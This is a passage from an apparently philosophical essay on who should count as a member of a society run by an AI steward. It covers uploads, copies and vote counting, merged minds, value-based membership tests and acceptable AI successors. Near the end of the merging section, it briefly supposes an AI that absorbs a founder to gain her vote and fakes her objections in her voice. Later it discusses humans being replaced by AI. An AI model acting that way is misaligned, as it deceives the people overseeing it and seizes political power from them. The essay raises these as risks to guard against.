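The closest-continuer theory instead holds that a person survives as whichever later being is most closely related to her. The upload is Ruth if the scan destroys her brain, but not if the scan leaves it intact. A steward that adopted this theory would give the upload Ruth's place only in the first case, so anyone who wanted an upload with full standing would have a reason to choose a scan that destroys the brain.

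| View | The scan destroys Ruth's brain | Circuits replace it bit by bit | The scan leaves it intact |
|---|---|---|---|
| A person is an organism | Ruth dies | Ruth dies once too little of the animal is left | the woman is Ruth |
| An upload is a copy | Ruth dies | Ruth probably dies | the woman is Ruth |
| Closest continuer | the upload is Ruth | the result is Ruth | the woman is Ruth |
| Psychological criterion, with any cause | the upload is Ruth | the result is Ruth | strictly, neither is Ruth |

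The last entry follows from Parfit's definition, though it looks like a mistake. His psychological criterion requires that no other person is also continuous with the original, because one person can't be identical to two. A harmless scan leaves two people continuous with the original Ruth. A steward that applied the criterion literally would therefore remove her, a founder, from its list while she was still alive and well.

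### Parfit's claim that identity is not what matters

Parfit instead argues that dying while a replica lives on is about as good as ordinary survival, though it is natural to think it almost as bad as ordinary death. In his best-known story, a machine on Earth records the state of every cell in his body, destroys the body, and radios the information to Mars, where another machine builds a replica. He gets used to travelling this way. Then a new scanner copies him without destroying him but damages his heart, and he learns that he will die within days while his replica lives on for forty years. The replica promises to look after his wife and children and to finish his book.

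Parfit's reason is that being the same person consists only of these connections and continuities. He compares a person to a nation. France's existence just involves its citizens living together in certain ways on its territory, and someone who knew all of that would have no further fact about France to discover. If persons are like this, then once the man on Earth knows how the replica will remember, plan and love, he knows everything that could matter. Parfit calls what matters *relation R*, which is psychological connectedness and continuity with any cause.

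If Parfit is right, a steward that has measured all the connections between Ruth and the upload can stop investigating. Whether to call the upload "Ruth" is then a decision about how to treat it, which the steward can base on what those connections are good for. People who believe in a soul, or in some other deep fact about identity, will disagree. They think the upload either is Ruth or isn't, whatever a scan shows.

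Parfit also discusses an imaginary community in which people over thirty step into a replicator once a year to stay young. If a person is identical to her brain, as the philosopher Thomas Nagel believed, then nobody there lives for more than a year after turning thirty. Parfit calls the inhabitants series-persons, each of whom has a long life in a succession of bodies, and he thinks that people who love one of them ought to go on loving her after each replication. A steward's constitution could similarly say that a place belongs to a series, running from the woman alive at the founding through whatever continues her mind, without settling whether the series is one person.

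By Parfit's measure, the upload has a better claim than one might expect. On the day of the scan it has nearly all the connections that Ruth has. If Ruth stays in her body for 500 years, she will have about 0.5 per cent of the connections she had at the founding. Someone who keeps Ruth on the list after 500 years but refuses the fresh upload must be relying on the body or brain, not the mind.

### If the upload is somebody new

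If Olson or Schneider is right that the upload is a new person with Ruth's memories, it has no claim to her place, her savings or her marriage. It would not count as humanity's descendant under continuity or biological descent, but it would under descent by making.

Even if the upload is not Ruth, its moral status need not be lower. Bostrom and Shulman propose that two beings with the same functioning and the same conscious experience have the same moral status, however they came to exist. On that view, the steward would owe the upload the same concern as anyone else with such a mind. If Ruth were dead, the upload would also be the best available witness to what she had wanted, as a very close friend might be. The steward could therefore consult it about her wishes without believing that it was her.

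Whether a person survives uploading matters most to people who have not yet uploaded. If a destructive scan kills the person and creates someone new, a steward that offered free scans to everyone would end up killing its founding population with their consent, and billions of uploads would be grateful for it. Bostrom and Shulman tentatively suggest that an emulation can be a way of surviving, comparable to waking from a coma. On Finneron-Burns's definition, however, humanity would have ended even if everyone in the founding population had survived as an upload.

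Even if a steward can't settle whether an upload is the original person, wrongly counting destructive scanning as survival would be a worse mistake than wrongly treating an existing upload as Ruth. The second mistake would let a stranger with Ruth's memories use her house, while the first would lead to deaths that no later discovery could reverse. The steward could therefore be generous to existing uploads without treating a planned destructive scan as harmless. Anyone who wanted the scan could wait until her body was failing, when she would have little to lose, or choose the gradual method if engineers ever made it work.

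Philosophers are too divided for a steward to follow the majority with confidence. Chalmers cites the 2009 PhilPapers survey of 931 professional philosophers, in which 34 per cent accepted or leaned towards a psychological view of personal identity, 17 per cent a biological view, and 12 per cent the view that identity is a further fact. The survey had no question about uploading, but 38 per cent favoured the view that you would survive a teletransporter that rebuilds you from new matter, and 31 per cent the view that you would die.

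| Respondents' view of identity | Teletransportation is survival | It is death |
|---|---|---|
| Psychological | 67% | 22% |
| Biological | 12% | 70% |
| Further fact | 33% | 47% |
| All respondents | 38% | 31% |

In the first survey of professional philosophers, more than a fifth of those who favoured a psychological view of personal identity still thought that a teletransported traveller died. This suggests that many of them cared about what caused the continuity as well as the continuity itself. Uploading is harder to accept than teletransportation, since the traveller at least gets a human body at the other end. The 2020 survey added a question about uploading, and roughly twice as many respondents chose death as survival. The people a steward would offer scans to might answer quite differently from philosophers.

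### How close anyone is to an upload

*State of Brain Emulation Report 2025* (Zanichelli, Schons and colleagues, 2025) separates simulation from emulation. A simulation gives the right outputs by any means, while an emulation gives them by reproducing the causes at work inside the original, at some chosen level of detail. The report's example of a simulation is a language model trained on someone's diary. The model may imitate the writer's style and opinions very well, but if asked about a childhood event that the diary leaves out, it will probably make something up. An emulation would find the memory or report that there was none.

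Parfit has a similar case. A climber is knocked unconscious, a friend later tells him what was shouted just before he fell, and years afterwards he seems to remember hearing it. The shout was real, but he is recalling the friend's story rather than remembering the shout. This distinction matters for what Chalmers calls reconstructive uploading, in which a superintelligence rebuilds a dead person from letters, videos and medical scans. On the widest version of Parfit's psychological criterion, which allows any cause, an accurate enough reconstruction would continue the original person. A steward using that version would need a way to tell accurate reconstructions from plausible inventions without being able to ask the original person.

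As of September 2025, nobody was close to emulating a human brain. Researchers have complete wiring diagrams, or *connectomes*, for the roundworm *C. elegans* and for adult fruit flies. In the mouse, the largest densely mapped piece is a cubic millimetre of visual cortex with about 120,000 neurons and 523 million synapses. The largest human piece is also about a cubic millimetre, less than a millionth of the brain, and researchers have fully checked only 104 of its roughly 16,000 cells.

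The cost of mapping a brain's connections has fallen from an estimated $16,500 per neuron for the first worm connectome to about $100 in recent work on larval zebrafish. Even at the zebrafish price, mapping the roughly 86 billion neurons of a human brain would cost $8.6 trillion, and human neurons are larger and harder to trace. The images would fill 2 to 2.8 zettabytes (a zettabyte is a trillion gigabytes), though new compression methods can shrink such data by up to 128 times.

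To emulate a brain, an engineer needs to know how its cells behave as well as how they are wired. Researchers study this behaviour by recording living brains, but no one has yet recorded more than 90 per cent of the neurons in any animal at once with each cell distinguishable. The nearest approaches are about 80 per cent of a larval zebrafish brain and about half the nervous system of the worm, and most such recordings sample too slowly to catch individual nerve impulses. Zanichelli and colleagues expect recordings of whole mammalian brains to remain extremely difficult for the foreseeable future, so anyone who wanted to emulate a person would have to infer how that person's neurons work from their structure and chemistry, which nobody yet knows how to do reliably. Some groups have run simulations approaching the size of a human brain on large clusters of graphics processors, but they used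 simplified neurons and ran the simulations to test the hardware.

Mapping at this level of detail also destroys the brain. Technicians fix it chemically after death, slice it into sections tens of nanometres thick, and photograph each one. Unless another method overtakes this one, the first human uploads will come from destructive scans, the kind philosophers disagree about most, since some think the person survives and others think the person dies. A steward may have to take a position on destructive uploading long before anyone can offer gradual uploading.

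An emulation that could not learn would raise a further problem. The report ranks models partly by how much their connections can change, from networks that never alter to ones that grow and prune connections as living tissue does. An upload with fixed connections might wake up with all Ruth's memories but form no lasting new ones. Each day would be connected to the original scan but hardly at all to the day before, so the days would not form a chain, and the steward would have something more like a detailed, talking record of Ruth at the time of the scan.

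### Every child starts a new chain

Tomas was born after the founding. Like every newborn, he was psychologically continuous with no one, because at birth he remembered nothing any founder had done and was carrying out nobody's plans. A steward whose only rule was continuity of mind would have to exclude Tomas, his children and everyone born after them. It would serve only the founders and whatever continued their minds, and if no founder uploaded or stopped ageing, it would have no one left to serve in about 120 years.

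A rule based on continuity of mind alone would work better for a species Parfit imagines, whose members reproduce by dividing, as amoebae do. The first of them, Eve, splits into two people, each of whom begins life with all of Eve's memories and intentions, and later generations divide in the same way. The fiftieth person in a line may share nothing distinctive with Eve, but an unbroken chain links them, and Parfit calls that person one of Eve's *descendant selves*. For this species, continuity of mind and descent would be the same thing, so a steward could admit all future generations by a single rule. Among humans, only copying would produce descendants with this continuity, so the rule would let Ruth add to the constituency by having herself scanned but not by having a baby.

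Teaching creates too few psychological connections between parents and children to meet the steward's threshold. Tomas speaks Ruth's language, believes many things because she told him, and may one day finish planting the orchard she planned. On the widest version, these could count as psychological connections. But they amount to far less than half of the connections between Ruth today and Ruth yesterday, they take years to form, and the newborn has none of them. If the steward lowered the threshold enough to include Tomas at twenty, it would also include Juno, whom Ruth taught for just as long, and perhaps a neighbour who once took her advice.

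Infants alive at the founding are an awkward case too. A founder might be six months old on the first day, and thirty years later the woman who grew from that baby might claim her membership. She remembers nothing from before the age of three, and it is doubtful whether a baby has enough lasting intentions and traits for a chain of strong connectedness to run through its first months. Under a strict reading of the rule, the infant founder might no longer exist and the woman might be a different person. A founder whose dementia had broken the chain might also lose membership.

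The steward can avoid both problems by keeping a member on its list for as long as either the living body or the chain of mind continues. The infant and the patient with dementia would stay because their bodies are alive, and the upload and the woman who rewrites herself over centuries would stay because their chains of mind continue. This rule would work well for keeping members, but the steward would still need another to admit Tomas. Whether that second rule followed biology, making or something else would determine who most of the members were within a few generations.

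## Copies and merged minds: how many members are there?

A steward can keep a member on its list for as long as her body or her chain of mind continues. This rule works while there is only one of her, but an upload is software and can run on two computers at once. Suppose technicians pause Ruth's upload on Monday night and restart it on two machines on Tuesday morning. Both minds remember Monday, and both want to ring Tomas. The steward now has to decide how many members to count.

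### Neither, one or both

The steward could choose between the two only by tossing a coin, since nothing except the room distinguishes them. Parfit examines the other answers using a case in which each half of a man's brain is transplanted into a new body. If only one transplant had succeeded, the man would have lived on as that patient, and it is hard to see how a second success could turn survival into failure. Since one person can't be identical to two, Parfit concludes that the man is neither patient, but has lost nothing that matters because relation R links him to both.

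David Lewis wanted to preserve the idea that the man survives as both resulting people. On his account, there were two people from the start, who shared a body and a stream of thought until the operation, as two roads can share a stretch of tarmac before they fork. According to Parfit, Lewis counts people at any moment by whether they have been identical up to then, so before the operation we may harmlessly speak of one person, though there are really two.

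Taken literally, Parfit's answer would make Ruth lose her place, as with the harmless scan, and a thief could cause this by copying her file. Lewis's answer keeps both minds on the list but makes the number of founders depend on later events. If Ruth's line one day contained a million copies, a million people would have shared her body at the founding, and a promise of one vote per founder would have given her a million votes.

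One might say instead that a single person now has two bodies. *What Matters in Survival* tests this idea with a case in which the two fight a duel and one dies. It is unclear whether that is a murder or half a suicide. A steward would face the same puzzle in any election where one body voted yes and the other no.

### What people say about a man in two places

Many philosophers assume that our ordinary idea of a person rules out being in two places at once. In *Personal Identity and Persisting as Many*, Weaver and Turri tested this on Americans recruited online. Participants read about Derek, who enters a teletransporter on Earth. In one version, a figure steps out on Venus and hugs Derek's wife while another steps out on Mars and hugs his mother. Seventy per cent said Derek hugged both women. When a figure arrived only on Venus, 86 per cent said Derek hugged his wife and someone else hugged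 his mother.

Seventy-three per cent gave this kind of answer when surgeons put half of Derek's brain into each of two new bodies. In later versions most people still did so when the two figures spent a week apart, or when one gained five pounds and the other lost five. Support was weaker when people were asked where Derek was at the end of the story, with only 56 per cent ticking both planets and 51 per cent ticking both recovery rooms.

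De Freitas and Rips (2024), in *Is Personal Identity Intransitive?*, suspected that people say "both" without really thinking of one person as two. They asked participants to imagine being copied in a laboratory while the original stayed alive. When the story described the copy only from outside, 87 per cent said that only the original was them, and 13 per cent said that both were. In another story, a man named Derek vanished and two equal copies appeared. Here 62 per cent said both were Derek, and 57 per cent said both could get into bed with his wife. In the last experiment, participants imagined being in two houses at once, and only 26 per cent reported imagining two consciousnesses.

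These findings are awkward for a steward that wants to follow public opinion. If technicians copy the upload while it is running, the case resembles the one with a surviving original, and most people would probably call only the first mind Ruth's upload. If they pause it and start two copies from the paused state, most might accept both as hers. But a copy's right to vote should not depend on whether technicians paused the upload first.

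An experiment by Woike and colleagues, which De Freitas and Rips describe, may be a better guide. The researchers asked people how they would divide $100,000 between two future copies of themselves, and most split it evenly. People can evidently accept two successors without thinking that two should get twice as much in total as one.

### Half the votes for one upload

If one upload made 8 billion copies of itself in a world of 8 billion biological people, with one vote each, the upload and its copies would have one more vote than everyone else combined. If the upload and every copy could each pay for enough hardware to make one more copy a day, they would have a majority on the thirty-third day. Shulman and Bostrom point out that such a majority would also control transfer payments and the system of property rights, so it could vote to give itself money for more computers.

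If a constitution gives each member one vote but doesn't define "member," the first mind to copy itself in bulk would settle who counts as a member, so the question would not stay open for later generations.

Some people might accept the result. In the interview *Jeff Sebo on digital minds*, the philosopher says the answer depends on what voting is for. If elections collect different points of view to find the truth, 8 billion copies that reason alike add almost nothing to the first. If elections only add up preferences, it does not matter that many voters reason alike, though Sebo still worries about a tyranny of the majority. A steward might take the second view and still object that this majority created itself by copying.

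### Splitting votes, earning them, or rationing copies

One remedy is to give each original person one share, no matter how many minds now continue her. Shulman and Bostrom suggest that someone who makes duplicates might have to split her voting power with them, so copying would not create extra votes.

Making copies share the original's one vote is harsh on a copy that has lived for a century. By then, one of the two minds from Tuesday's copying might have moved to Mars, married, and come to disagree with the other about nearly everything. It would still have half a vote, while a baby born that Tuesday would have had a full vote for about eighty years. Sharing also exposes the original to theft, because somebody who stole the file and ran 999 copies with altered loyalties would control 99.9 per cent of the victim's vote. Bostrom and Shulman suggest limiting the political power of copies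 that come from illegal mass replication, which would protect the victim as well as other voters.

Alternatively, shares could grow as copies diverge. If each copy keeps 90 per cent of its connections per decade, the rate assumed for Ruth earlier, and the copies forget independently, then after n decades two copies still have a fraction s = 0.81^n of their original mind in common. The steward could give a line of N copies 1 + (N − 1)(1 − s) votes in total. On the day of copying, s is 1 and the line has one vote. After a century, s is 0.12 and two copies have 1.88 votes, or 0.94 each.

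That is fair to the copy on Mars, but 8 billion copies would by then have about 7 billion votes, or 47 per cent of the total if the rest of the population had not grown. The wait might also be short if, as Shulman and Bostrom think, digital minds could run at least thousands of times faster than human ones. At a thousand times the speed, a century of experience takes about five weeks. Copies could also diverge by taking up different hobbies while keeping the same political programme. If the steward measured political disagreement instead, it would have to examine members' opinions before deciding how much their votes should count.

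The remaining option is to limit copying itself. Shulman and Bostrom ask what we would do if people could have a baby every few minutes by pouring garden debris into a biochemical reactor. They expect the law would restrict reproduction, perhaps by issuing a limited number of permits or by making parents post a bond to cover the child's needs. A copy made with a permit could then receive a full vote on the same terms as a child, and after a century it would be an ordinary citizen.

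Enforcing such limits requires knowing what private computers are running. Bostrom and Shulman accept this and suggest a digital inspector that reports whether it found a crime, then erases its memories of the visit. Some copies would still go undetected. If a secret copy were discovered after a hundred years, denying it a vote forever would punish it for what its maker did. Making every unlicensed copy wait a long time before it could vote would remove most of the advantage of creating one, without excluding the copy permanently.

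| Remedy | 8 billion copies on the first day | One of two copies after a century |
|---|---|---|
| One share per original person | one vote for the whole line | half a vote |
| Shares that grow with divergence | one vote for the whole line | 0.94 of a vote |
| Limits on copying | nearly all illegal | a full vote if licensed |

A combination looks better than any of these alone. A quota could fix how many full votes a line of copies may ever have, and the copies could share one vote until the new ones had lived long enough to get their own. But a rule about copies would not stop a company from training a billion designed minds with different memories and the same opinion about company tax. Bostrom and Shulman argue that once somebody can mass-produce minds that reliably support any cause, a democracy must either change the rule of one person, one vote or regulate the creation of such minds.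 The quota therefore has to cover every new voter, including designed minds.

### Copies that need very little

Dividing one vote among several copies of a mind does not reduce the pain each copy feels. Bostrom and Shulman hold that running the same program twice produces twice as much conscious experience, other things being equal, so a steward should give each copy full concern. Large families of copies therefore have strong claims on resources even if they have almost no votes.

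Shulman and Bostrom use the term *super-beneficiary* for a being that gets far more well-being than a human from the same resources. Digital minds might qualify because they need few resources to run, think fast or feel more intense pleasure. If the energy that keeps one human alive for a month could keep ten digital minds alive for a year, a steward with too little energy would have a strong reason to favour the digital minds. If every mind received the same universal basic income, the payment would fall below what a human needs to live on. If the steward tried to equalise benefits instead, the money would go to the minds with the lowest living costs, since the same sum could buy a year of life for one of them or a day for a human.

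"Sharing the World with Digital Minds" recommends a compromise in which super-beneficiaries receive 99.99 per cent of all resources and humans receive 0.01 per cent. Someone who wants to maximise total welfare should think this almost as good as giving everything to the super-beneficiaries. Ordinary humans might think it at least 90 per cent as good as keeping everything, because an economy of digital minds could be enormously rich.

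The compromise depends on who counts as human. If uploads count and the reserved fund pays every human equally, an upload with 8 billion copies would collect half the fund in a world with 8 billion other people. A fund that paid one share to each original person and their copies together would avoid this.

The majority would also have to keep its side of the bargain. Shulman and Bostrom suggest creating a supermajority of contented digital minds that want to uphold it, though they ask whether engineering minds to consent is objectionable. A steward has another reason for caution, because a faction could use the same technique to build voters who wanted to end the bargain.

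### When two members become one

If Ruth's upload and Juno merged, the resulting mind could not keep every trait of both. As a handout from MIT OpenCourseWare on Parfit's 1971 paper explains, a merged mind can't be both an optimist and a pessimist, or both intend and not intend to go shopping. Parfit therefore thought it less absurd to call fusion death than to call division death. Minds that were more alike would lose less by merging.

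The steward could let the merged mind keep two votes, so the partners would lose nothing. But one mind would then have twice as many votes as each of its neighbours, and if a village of 500 merged into a mind that never died, that mind would have 500 votes for ever. If the merged mind had only one vote, a couple who wanted to merge would have a reason to stop just short of it, and a political party would have a reason to encourage its opponents to merge. The steward could also treat the merged mind as a newcomer who must apply for admission. The couple would then risk losing their membership, and two debtors could merge to escape their debts.

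In an example retold by Weaver and Turri, Parfit imagines that he can disconnect the two halves of his brain at will and reconnect them later. He is short of time in a mathematics exam, so he divides his mind, tries a different method in each half, and reunites the halves to write down the answer. He thinks it natural to say that both streams of thought were his.

A man who divides his mind to sit an exam and then reunites the halves should not gain or lose a vote. He would end with two votes if each half received a full vote and fusion kept both, or with none if every fusion created a new person who was not yet a member. He ends with one if the halves share his vote while they are apart and pool it when they rejoin. For partners who started as separate members, the steward could apply the same rule, letting them keep their pooled votes while either could still leave and reducing the votes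 to one after that. This would reward couples for keeping separation possible, which is probably good.

### In defence of hiveminds

Danaher and Petersen's *In Defence of the Hivemind Society* argues that people should be open to merging in much larger groups. They imagine a visit from a collective like the Borg, the *Star Trek* villains who absorb every society they meet, except that this one asks permission.

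Danaher and Petersen define a hivemind broadly as a group of individuals who together form a further agent with some moral significance. A couple or a firm may already qualify. In their narrow sense, the individuals have dissolved into the collective, cannot be recovered from it, and have no moral value of their own. Danaher and Petersen see no sharp line between the two. They measure how closely a group has merged by its *rational unity*, meaning shared beliefs, aims and plans, and its *phenomenological unity*, meaning shared experience. A good company can have high rational unity even though its employees don't feel each other's sensations.

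One case for merging minds appeals to things people already value. Friends and lovers try to break down the barriers between them, and a shared mind would have none. Large scientific problems already need teams in which no one understands the whole paper. People who stopped seeing themselves as separate would have less reason to be selfish. Many people find meaning in belonging to something larger, and a collective could outlive any of its members.

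Critics reply that individuality is hard to give up. The philosopher Christine Korsgaard argues that the drives inside one body must settle on a single plan because they have only that body to act with. Tim Christie adds that humans are separate organisms, unlike bees in a hive. Danaher and Petersen answer that both points depend on present technology, as Korsgaard and Christie accept. They also mention the philosopher Galen Strawson, who says he has no strong sense of being the same self over time.

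Another objection is that regimes that put the group before the individual have killed millions. Danaher and Petersen reply that communists wanted to end capitalism, not to form one mind, and that much of the suffering came from coercion. They would therefore require consent. A further complaint is that nobody can validly consent to losing the self that consents. They answer that joining a narrow hivemind is less like selling oneself into slavery than like choosing euthanasia, because the self ends rather than continuing without freedom. They advise people to try milder forms before doing anything irreversible.

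The comparison with euthanasia weakens the promise of a longer life. If joining the hivemind ends Ruth, she won't live through the centuries that follow. Danaher and Petersen say that parts of her, including some of her sentience, would carry on inside it, but that may be much less than she hoped for when she signed. A steward should treat an invitation to dissolve into a hivemind as seriously as an offer of destructive scanning, even if the recruiters are gentle.

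Their definition also suggests how to count. The steward could count everyone in a collective who could still leave and carry on as a separate person. It should count only people who were members before they joined the collective. Otherwise it would have to count every citizen twice, because a surgeon could in principle divide an ordinary brain. By this test, a company of 10,000 people has 10,000 members, while a narrow hivemind of the same people has one at most.

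### Minds that overlap

Two people could share part of their mental life without fully merging into one mind. Suppose a link between their brains makes Ruth and Tomas feel the very same toothache. Luke Roelofs and Jeff Sebo discuss cases like this in *Overlapping Minds and the Hedonic Calculus*. Counting the toothache twice, once for each person, seems right if it is all they share, but wrong if they share nearly everything and so look like a single subject. Roelofs and Sebo suggest that these judgements can be reconciled if a feeling's effect on someone's welfare depends on the rest of that person's mind. The toothache would then be worse for Ruth than for Tomas if it spoils a concert for her and he hardly notices it.

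Votes raise fewer difficulties, because Ruth and Tomas can share a toothache and still disagree about the harbour. The steward can give them one vote each as long as it can ask one without getting the other's answer. Responsibility is harder to divide. *Jeff Sebo on digital minds* discusses whether anyone could punish one of two connected minds for a crime and spare the other. If the steward imprisoned Tomas and Ruth felt whatever he felt, it would be punishing her too.

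### A human inside a much larger AI

The membership rule is harder to apply when the merging minds are unequal. When two similar people fuse, each may keep about half of what made them distinctive. But suppose Ruth merges with an AI that has a million times the computing power of her brain. If the new mind's character is a blend weighted by computing power, Ruth contributes one part in a million and loses nearly everything that made her distinctive, even though the new mind remembers her childhood perfectly.

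Size alone is a bad test, however. If Ruth doubled her mental capacity every year with modules that worked only for her, her original brain would be less than a millionth of the whole after twenty years. She would have changed a great deal, but her mind would still be connected from each day to the next, and no other agent would have entered it. Ordinary growing up is similar, since most of what an adult knows was not in her head at age two.

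Memory is a bad test as well. A large AI could absorb Ruth's memories and store them among a trillion other files. It could report nearly everything she had done and wanted, and a steward that tested only for memory would conclude that Ruth was still present. Any AI, or the steward itself, could then gain a founder's vote by absorbing one willing founder.

A better test is whether Ruth's wishes still make a difference. If she changed her mind about the orchard, could she say so without the AI composing her answer, and would the combined mind act differently? Could she leave? As long as the answers are yes, she is a member with a powerful partner. She keeps her one vote, and the partner gains none through her. Once nobody is left who could object or withdraw, the human part no longer makes the combined mind a member, even if all her memories are still stored.

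The steward may find it very hard to tell when an AI has dissolved Ruth, since the AI could produce convincing objections in her voice. The steward could ask her to disconnect for a week every few years and say, while alone, whether she wanted to go back. If she refused or could no longer manage it, the steward could suspend her vote while continuing to protect whatever in the combined mind could still suffer. Some people would refuse because a week apart would be miserable, and they would lose their votes even though they had not been dissolved. That is a real harm, but a smaller one than letting an AI vote for everyone it has absorbed.

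## Likeness of values: counting those who care about what we care about

Under a rule of value similarity, a being belongs if its values lie within a set distance of those of a chosen reference group, such as the founding population. Biological descent, descent by making and continuity of mind all depend on a being's history, which this rule ignores. Juno would belong because it wants roughly what Ruth and her neighbours want, and would stop belonging if it came to want something very different.

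The rule appeals to people who want more than for their bloodline to survive. If Tomas's great-grandchildren enjoyed torture and loved nobody, Ruth might feel that everything she cared about had been lost and prefer a future of kind, curious machines.

### Whose values, which values and what distance

To apply the rule, the steward must measure values. Suppose it asks everyone to divide 100 points among four things they might care about for their own sake. The distance between two people is the fraction of points one would have to move to match the other, or ½ Σ|aᵢ − bᵢ|, where a and b are the two lists written as fractions. It is 0 for identical lists and 1 for lists with nothing in common. Brother Anselm, in the table, is a monk who was alive at the founding.

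| | Care for others | Freedom | Tradition | Discovery | Distance from the founders' average |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Founders' average | 40 | 25 | 20 | 15 | 0 |
| Juno | 35 | 20 | 5 | 40 | 0.25 |
| Brother Anselm | 20 | 5 | 65 | 10 | 0.45 |

With a limit of 0.30, Juno is in. Anselm is out, although he is a founder and has never harmed anyone.

The result depends first on whose values serve as the reference. If the steward measured against Anselm's abbey, where everyone answers as he does, Juno would be 0.60 away and would fail. The steward could also measure against the company that built it, everyone who has ever lived, or the founders as they would be after long reflection. The last option is close to the idea behind CEV, but nobody could check a single case without first working out what the founders would come to value.

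The list of values matters as much as the limit, because whoever writes the questionnaire can change who belongs by changing the list. If the steward drops tradition and rescales the remaining points, Anselm's distance falls to 0.17 and Juno's to 0.23. Both now pass, and the monk is closer to the founders than the machine is.

On the original list, a limit of 0.50 would admit both Anselm and Juno, and a limit of 0.20 would exclude both. Any limit that admits Anselm also admits Juno, because Juno is closer to the average.

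A questionnaire is a crude test, and people lie when membership is at stake. A company could train a designed mind to answer exactly as the average founder does. The steward might do better to watch how people act when getting what they want requires a sacrifice, but a patient impostor could pass that test too.

### Measured against the founders or against the parents

Values shift between generations even when nobody edits anything. Suppose each generation moves 0.05 away from the one before, always in the same direction, and the limit is 0.30. Measured against the founders, the first generation born after the founding is at 0.05. The sixth is at exactly 0.30 and still passes, but the seventh is at 0.35 and fails, even though it has moved no further from its parents than earlier generations moved from theirs. With thirty years between generations, this happens about two centuries after the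 founding.

If the steward measures each generation against its parents instead, the distance is always 0.05 and no generation fails. After twenty generations of steady drift, the founders' descendants would share no values with them, but all would still be members.

Steady drift in one direction is the worst case. If each generation shifted at random, later shifts would often undo earlier ones, and the typical distance after n generations would be about 0.05√n. That distance would reach 0.30 after 36 generations, or roughly a thousand years. Designed minds could reach it much sooner. If Juno's line produced a new generation every year and drifted steadily, it would fail in the seventh year.

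Comparing people's values with a fixed reference treats moral progress as drift. A steward appointed in 1500 to serve people who shared the values of that time might well have expelled anyone who thought heretics should be left in peace, and few people today would qualify. Comparing people's values with their parents' penalizes sudden change but overlooks slow change. It might exclude a slaveholder's daughter who became an abolitionist, yet it would include a family that grew slightly crueller in every generation.

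The steward could also compare everyone with the average of the present members, which changes as they do. But then someone could shift the average on purpose. If a company made as many minds like Juno as there were people, the average would move halfway towards Juno, and Anselm's distance from it would rise from 0.45 to 0.525 without any change in his beliefs.

### Founders who fail and strangers who pass

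Anselm's exclusion doesn't result only from the particular numbers used. Among billions of people there are hermits, fanatics, people who feel no pity and people who care about little except chess. An AI that learned its values from a huge amount of human writing may well end up closer to the human average than any of them. A limit narrow enough to exclude a strange AI is therefore likely to exclude some living humans too.

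One fix is to measure each being against the nearest founder instead of the average. Every founder then qualifies, because their distance from themselves is zero, but so does any new mind that resembles the most cruel founder. A safer fix is to give all founders a permanent place and test only those who come later. But Tomas could still be excluded. As a newborn he had no points to divide, so the steward would have to admit him provisionally and test him when he grew up. Teenagers with unusual opinions would soon learn to hide them. A test that members can fail at any age also lets the steward expel people for what they think, which a rule based on biological descent does not.

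The rule readily admits beings outside the human family. Suppose a probe finds a species on another planet whose members look after their young, tell jokes, mourn their dead and argue about fairness, and the steward puts them at 0.15. They pass easily, though no human had any part in their existence and they have never heard of us. If membership brings a vote, billions of them could outvote the founders. Ruth could be delighted that they exist, and want the steward to treat them well, without considering them her descendants.

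*Why I am not a successionist*, a forum essay, makes the same point with animals. It contrasts human evolution from apes with a case in which chimps raise llamas for meat, and the llamas become clever and morally good, peacefully sterilise the chimps and take over the planet. However admirable, the llamas would not be the chimps' descendants. The essay favours a future in which our actual descendants spread through space, even if that happens more slowly and produces less total good. But it allows that building a worthy AI successor would make sense if human extinction were nearly inevitable.

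This exception suggests that value similarity is better used for choosing an heir. The founders may at some point have to decide to whom they would be content to leave the world, and that heir need not be a relative. The people who have written most about this question ask what would make an heir acceptable.

### What an acceptable heir would care about

The psychiatrist and blogger Scott Alexander compares two stories in *Should The Future Be Human?* (2024). In the first, AIs and cyborgs with recognisable hopes settle the galaxy, quarrel about politics and put up monuments, while humans stay on Earth or die out. In the second, a machine that wants only paperclips kills everyone and turns the galaxy into paperclips. Alexander thinks the default outcome lies somewhere between the two, and asks which features would make it "basically fine".

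He puts consciousness first, because erasing it from the universe might be a total loss. If we are lucky, anything clever enough to outcompete us will be conscious, but consciousness may belong to only a few kinds of information processing. He would also accept AIs more readily if they were distinct individuals. Millions of instances of a model already run at once, but a society of them might work more like a hive mind than a nation. He also hopes that AIs would have art, science, philosophy and curiosity. Some of these would appear whatever an AI's goal, since even an AI that only wanted to make paperclips would need physics. But music may be a by-product of how human brains work, and an AI optimised for a single goal might have none.

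Consciousness and individuality describe what a mind is, while curiosity is an interest it may have. The founders might insist on all of them, but a mind can have some without the others. An unfeeling AI could devote itself to making conscious people happy, and a conscious, artistic, philosophical being could want everyone else dead.

In Alexander's next example, scientists detect an alien fleet whose crews plan to kill all humans and take the Earth's resources. The aliens are more advanced than we are and presumably have hopes and dreams of their own, but he would still use any trick that might stop them, because they would be violating basic rights to life, liberty and property. He would be most willing to accept replacement by AI if it "didn't want to replace us by force". This condition is about how a being treats people who are different from it and in its way, and a being could meet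 all his other conditions but fail this one.

The neuroscientist Erik Hoel sets a narrower standard. In *How to prevent the coming inhuman future* (2022), he argues that keeping humanity human should be as central to longtermism as preventing extinction. A future civilisation passes his Shakespeare Test if it still contains things Shakespeare wrote about, such as jealous lovers and disappointing children, and if its members could still appreciate the plays. If it fails, Hoel thinks, family life and love must have changed so much that we should be horrified.

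Hoel considers four futures, three of which fail. In one of these, parents choose their children's genes. A gene for altruism can spread if rb + Be > c, where rb is the benefit to relatives weighted by kinship, Be is the further benefit to the group and c is the cost to the individual. Hoel argues that parents who can design a child will not want that child to bear the cost, so they will choose intelligence over empathy and produce beautiful, arrogant people with no interest in Shakespeare. He offers no evidence about what parents would choose, and many may want kind children. But his argument shows how Tomas's line could lose human values while keeping its human ancestry.

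In the second future, unconscious machines do most of the talking. In John Searle's Chinese Room thought experiment, a man who knows no Chinese answers Chinese messages by following rules in books. Hoel cites a survey in which fewer than 18 per cent of philosophers thought that the room understands Chinese. A machine of this sort could praise *Hamlet* without experiencing anything. The third future is a planetary group mind, in which billions of separate lives might be reduced to one stream of experience.

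Hoel also claims that our ethics cannot judge inhuman societies, because we have no idea what murder would mean to a mind that can copy itself without limit. If that is right, it is hard to see how we can call such societies horrible. He avoids this problem by taking it as an axiom that humanness is valuable in itself, but others can reject that axiom. The test is also easier to pass than it sounds. Juno has read all of Shakespeare and argues with Ruth about Cordelia, so it may pass on everything except whether it feels anything.

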